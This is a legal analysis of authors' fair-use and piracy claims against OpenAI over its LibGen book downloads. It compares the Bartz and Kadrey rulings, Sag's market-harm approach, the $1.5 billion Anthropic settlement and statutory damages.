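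The Authors Guild says that employees knew LibGen was illegal and that OpenAI hid its use of the site, but most of the messages it cites as proof are redacted. The visible evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it. Renaming the LibGen datasets in the GPT-3 paper looks like concealment, although companies often replace internal file names when they publish. The deletion over legal concerns shows that OpenAI saw a risk by 2022, but it doesn't show what employees believed in 2018.

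Messages between OpenAI's lawyers could explain the deletion. Law360 reported that in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company's in-house attorneys to hand over their communications about it. In December, the authors asked a Manhattan federal judge to leave that order in place.

OpenAI answers that it downloaded the books only to train the models that became GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that it trained none of the other five models in the case on material from LibGen. If that is right, the LibGen evidence has little bearing on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The authors reply that OpenAI put the books to several other uses, but the details are under seal.

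### One use or two

The authors do not cite *NXIVM* in their motion. They rely on treating the downloads as a separate use, not on OpenAI's bad faith.

The Copyright Alliance compares OpenAI to the people who downloaded free music in the early 2000s. Courts rejected fair use in those cases because the users got for free what they would ordinarily have had to buy. The Alliance also quotes *Texaco* to argue that a worthy final purpose does not excuse every copy made along the way. In that case, the Second Circuit said that a newspaper could not fill its reporters' shelves with photocopied books on journalism just because its business is reporting news.

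The music cases are a strong comparison in that OpenAI also avoided paying for copies, but a weaker one in the purpose of the downloads. People downloaded songs to listen to them, which is the ordinary use of a song, while OpenAI did not download novels for people to read.

OpenAI cites *Google Books* and *Connectix*, the PlayStation case, to show that downloading and training were one use. Sony complained in its appeal brief that Connectix "found and downloaded an illicit and unauthorized copy" of its software, and Connectix still won. But the Ninth Circuit did not explain why the source of the copy was unimportant, so the case supports OpenAI's argument only modestly.

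The two California judges who considered pirated books reached different conclusions. In *Bartz*, Alsup treated Anthropic's library of pirated books separately from training and found that every factor weighed against fair use for the library. He noted that Anthropic could have bought the books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". The pro-copyright blog Copyhype (2025) quotes this passage.

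Alsup also wrote that pirating a book that is available for sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company immediately trains on the book and then discards it. That reasoning would defeat OpenAI's argument, but Baker Botts notes that he said he did not need to rest his decision on it. Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them. OpenAI says it never built a "general purpose library" of that kind.

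In *Kadrey*, Chhabria considered the downloads in light of their purpose. Since training was transformative, he held that downloading books for training was too, and Meta won on the first factor. The result is awkward for the Alliance because there was little doubt that Meta knew the books were pirated. According to Copyhype, the company first tried to license books, then learned that most of the ones it wanted were on LibGen. It gave up on licensing after raising the matter with Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive.

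Chhabria thought piracy could still matter. He described the law on bad faith as unsettled, and he thought a developer's downloads would be relevant if they had helped shadow libraries keep operating. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had no evidence of that.

The New York authors have tried to supply evidence that the downloads caused harm. Their expert, Mark Seeley, quotes shadow library operators as saying that such libraries "were dying" until nearly all the major AI companies asked for their data. Because it connects the downloads to harm, this is more useful than another email suggesting that OpenAI knew it was doing wrong. But people who run a pirate site have reason to exaggerate its importance, and the published part of the quotation does not single out OpenAI or its 2018 downloads.

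Stein could combine the two approaches. *Google Books* gives him a good reason to treat downloading and training as a single use for books that OpenAI trained on. Alsup's approach makes more sense for any books that OpenAI downloaded but never trained on, because the transformative purpose of training does little to justify those copies. The authors need to show which of their books fall into the second group.

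The authors say OpenAI obtained LibGen books by torrenting, in which a computer collects pieces of a file from many other users and may upload pieces to them at the same time. Uploading can infringe the separate right to distribute copies, and a ruling that training is fair use would not obviously excuse it. Baker Botts notes that Chhabria left a claim of this kind against Meta undecided, and that music publishers brought a similar one against Anthropic in January 2026.

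### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling on piracy led to what Bruni calls one of the largest settlements in the history of US copyright litigation. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its downloads from LibGen and another shadow library, Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement covers about 480,000 books and pays roughly $3,000 for each before lawyers' fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, and it received no license for future training. Copyright owners of the listed books gave up their claims over past copying but can still sue over Claude's output.

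The price mostly reflects the risk of going to trial. US law lets the owner of a promptly registered work choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 480,000 books, damages would total $360 million at the usual minimum and $72 billion at the maximum for willful infringement.

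The settlement is not a precedent, and it does not show that OpenAI's downloads were unfair. It is also poor evidence of what a training license is worth, even though the payment is close to the $2,500 per title that HarperCollins offered its authors for one, because Anthropic had already won on the question of training and was paying to end a lawsuit over how it got the books.

### The price of a lawful copy

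Sag agrees that piracy can count against a developer, but he would not count it as bad faith or as a separate use. In a heading in his brief to Stein, he calls acquisition from "unsavory sources" a matter for the fourth factor. On his website, he explains that the issue is whether the developer bypassed a real market for lawful access. He says publishers generally did not sell digital book collections for training at the time. Stein would therefore have to decide whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a reasonable alternative.

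This is the most sensible of the three approaches. It ties the source of the books to harm, so the Supreme Court's doubts about bad faith do not defeat it, and it does not require Stein to divide one process into artificial pieces.

The answer could differ between OpenAI's two rounds of LibGen downloads. In late 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab, and buying millions of books would have been a large expense. After June 2019 it had a $1 billion investment. Anthropic later showed that a well-funded company could buy and scan books instead. Copyhype reports that Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent "tens of millions of dollars" on scanning.

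Sag's approach also raises the question of how much harm to count. If OpenAI downloaded a $15 novel instead of buying it, the lost sale was worth $15. The Authors Guild replies that courts must consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread, and quotes the Second Circuit's remark in *Hachette* that it is "difficult to compete with free". That harm depends on how the conduct is defined. The market would collapse if downloading books without paying became widespread, but if only developers training models did it, each book might lose a few dozen sales, one for every serious developer. The narrower definition fits OpenAI's use better, but the broader one is closer to how courts treated the music downloaders.

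### What the authors could win

If Stein accepts the argument about piracy, he could rule for OpenAI on training and still send the claims over the downloads to trial, or even hold OpenAI liable for them. The damages could be large. The authors' motion covers 194 books, for which the maximum statutory damages would be about $29 million, but certifying the proposed class could add a great many more. OpenAI's knowledge would also matter more for damages than it does for fair use, since willful infringement raises the maximum from $30,000 to $150,000 per book.

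The Alliance would gain less than the authors from a ruling against piracy. Its members want developers to pay for permission to train, and such a ruling would only require developers to obtain their copies lawfully. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy a used paperback, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything.

The argument is also much weaker for news. LibGen offered free copies of books that publishers were selling, so every download could replace a purchase. Newspapers put articles on their own websites, where software can often copy them without relying on a pirated copy. OpenAI says it gathers web text with the same techniques that search engines have used for decades. The publishers can object that OpenAI ignored robots.txt, but Stein has described that file as a mere request. They would have a better case for articles behind a paywall, because newspapers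 sell access to those, but they would have to show that OpenAI got around the paywall or took copies from someone who had.
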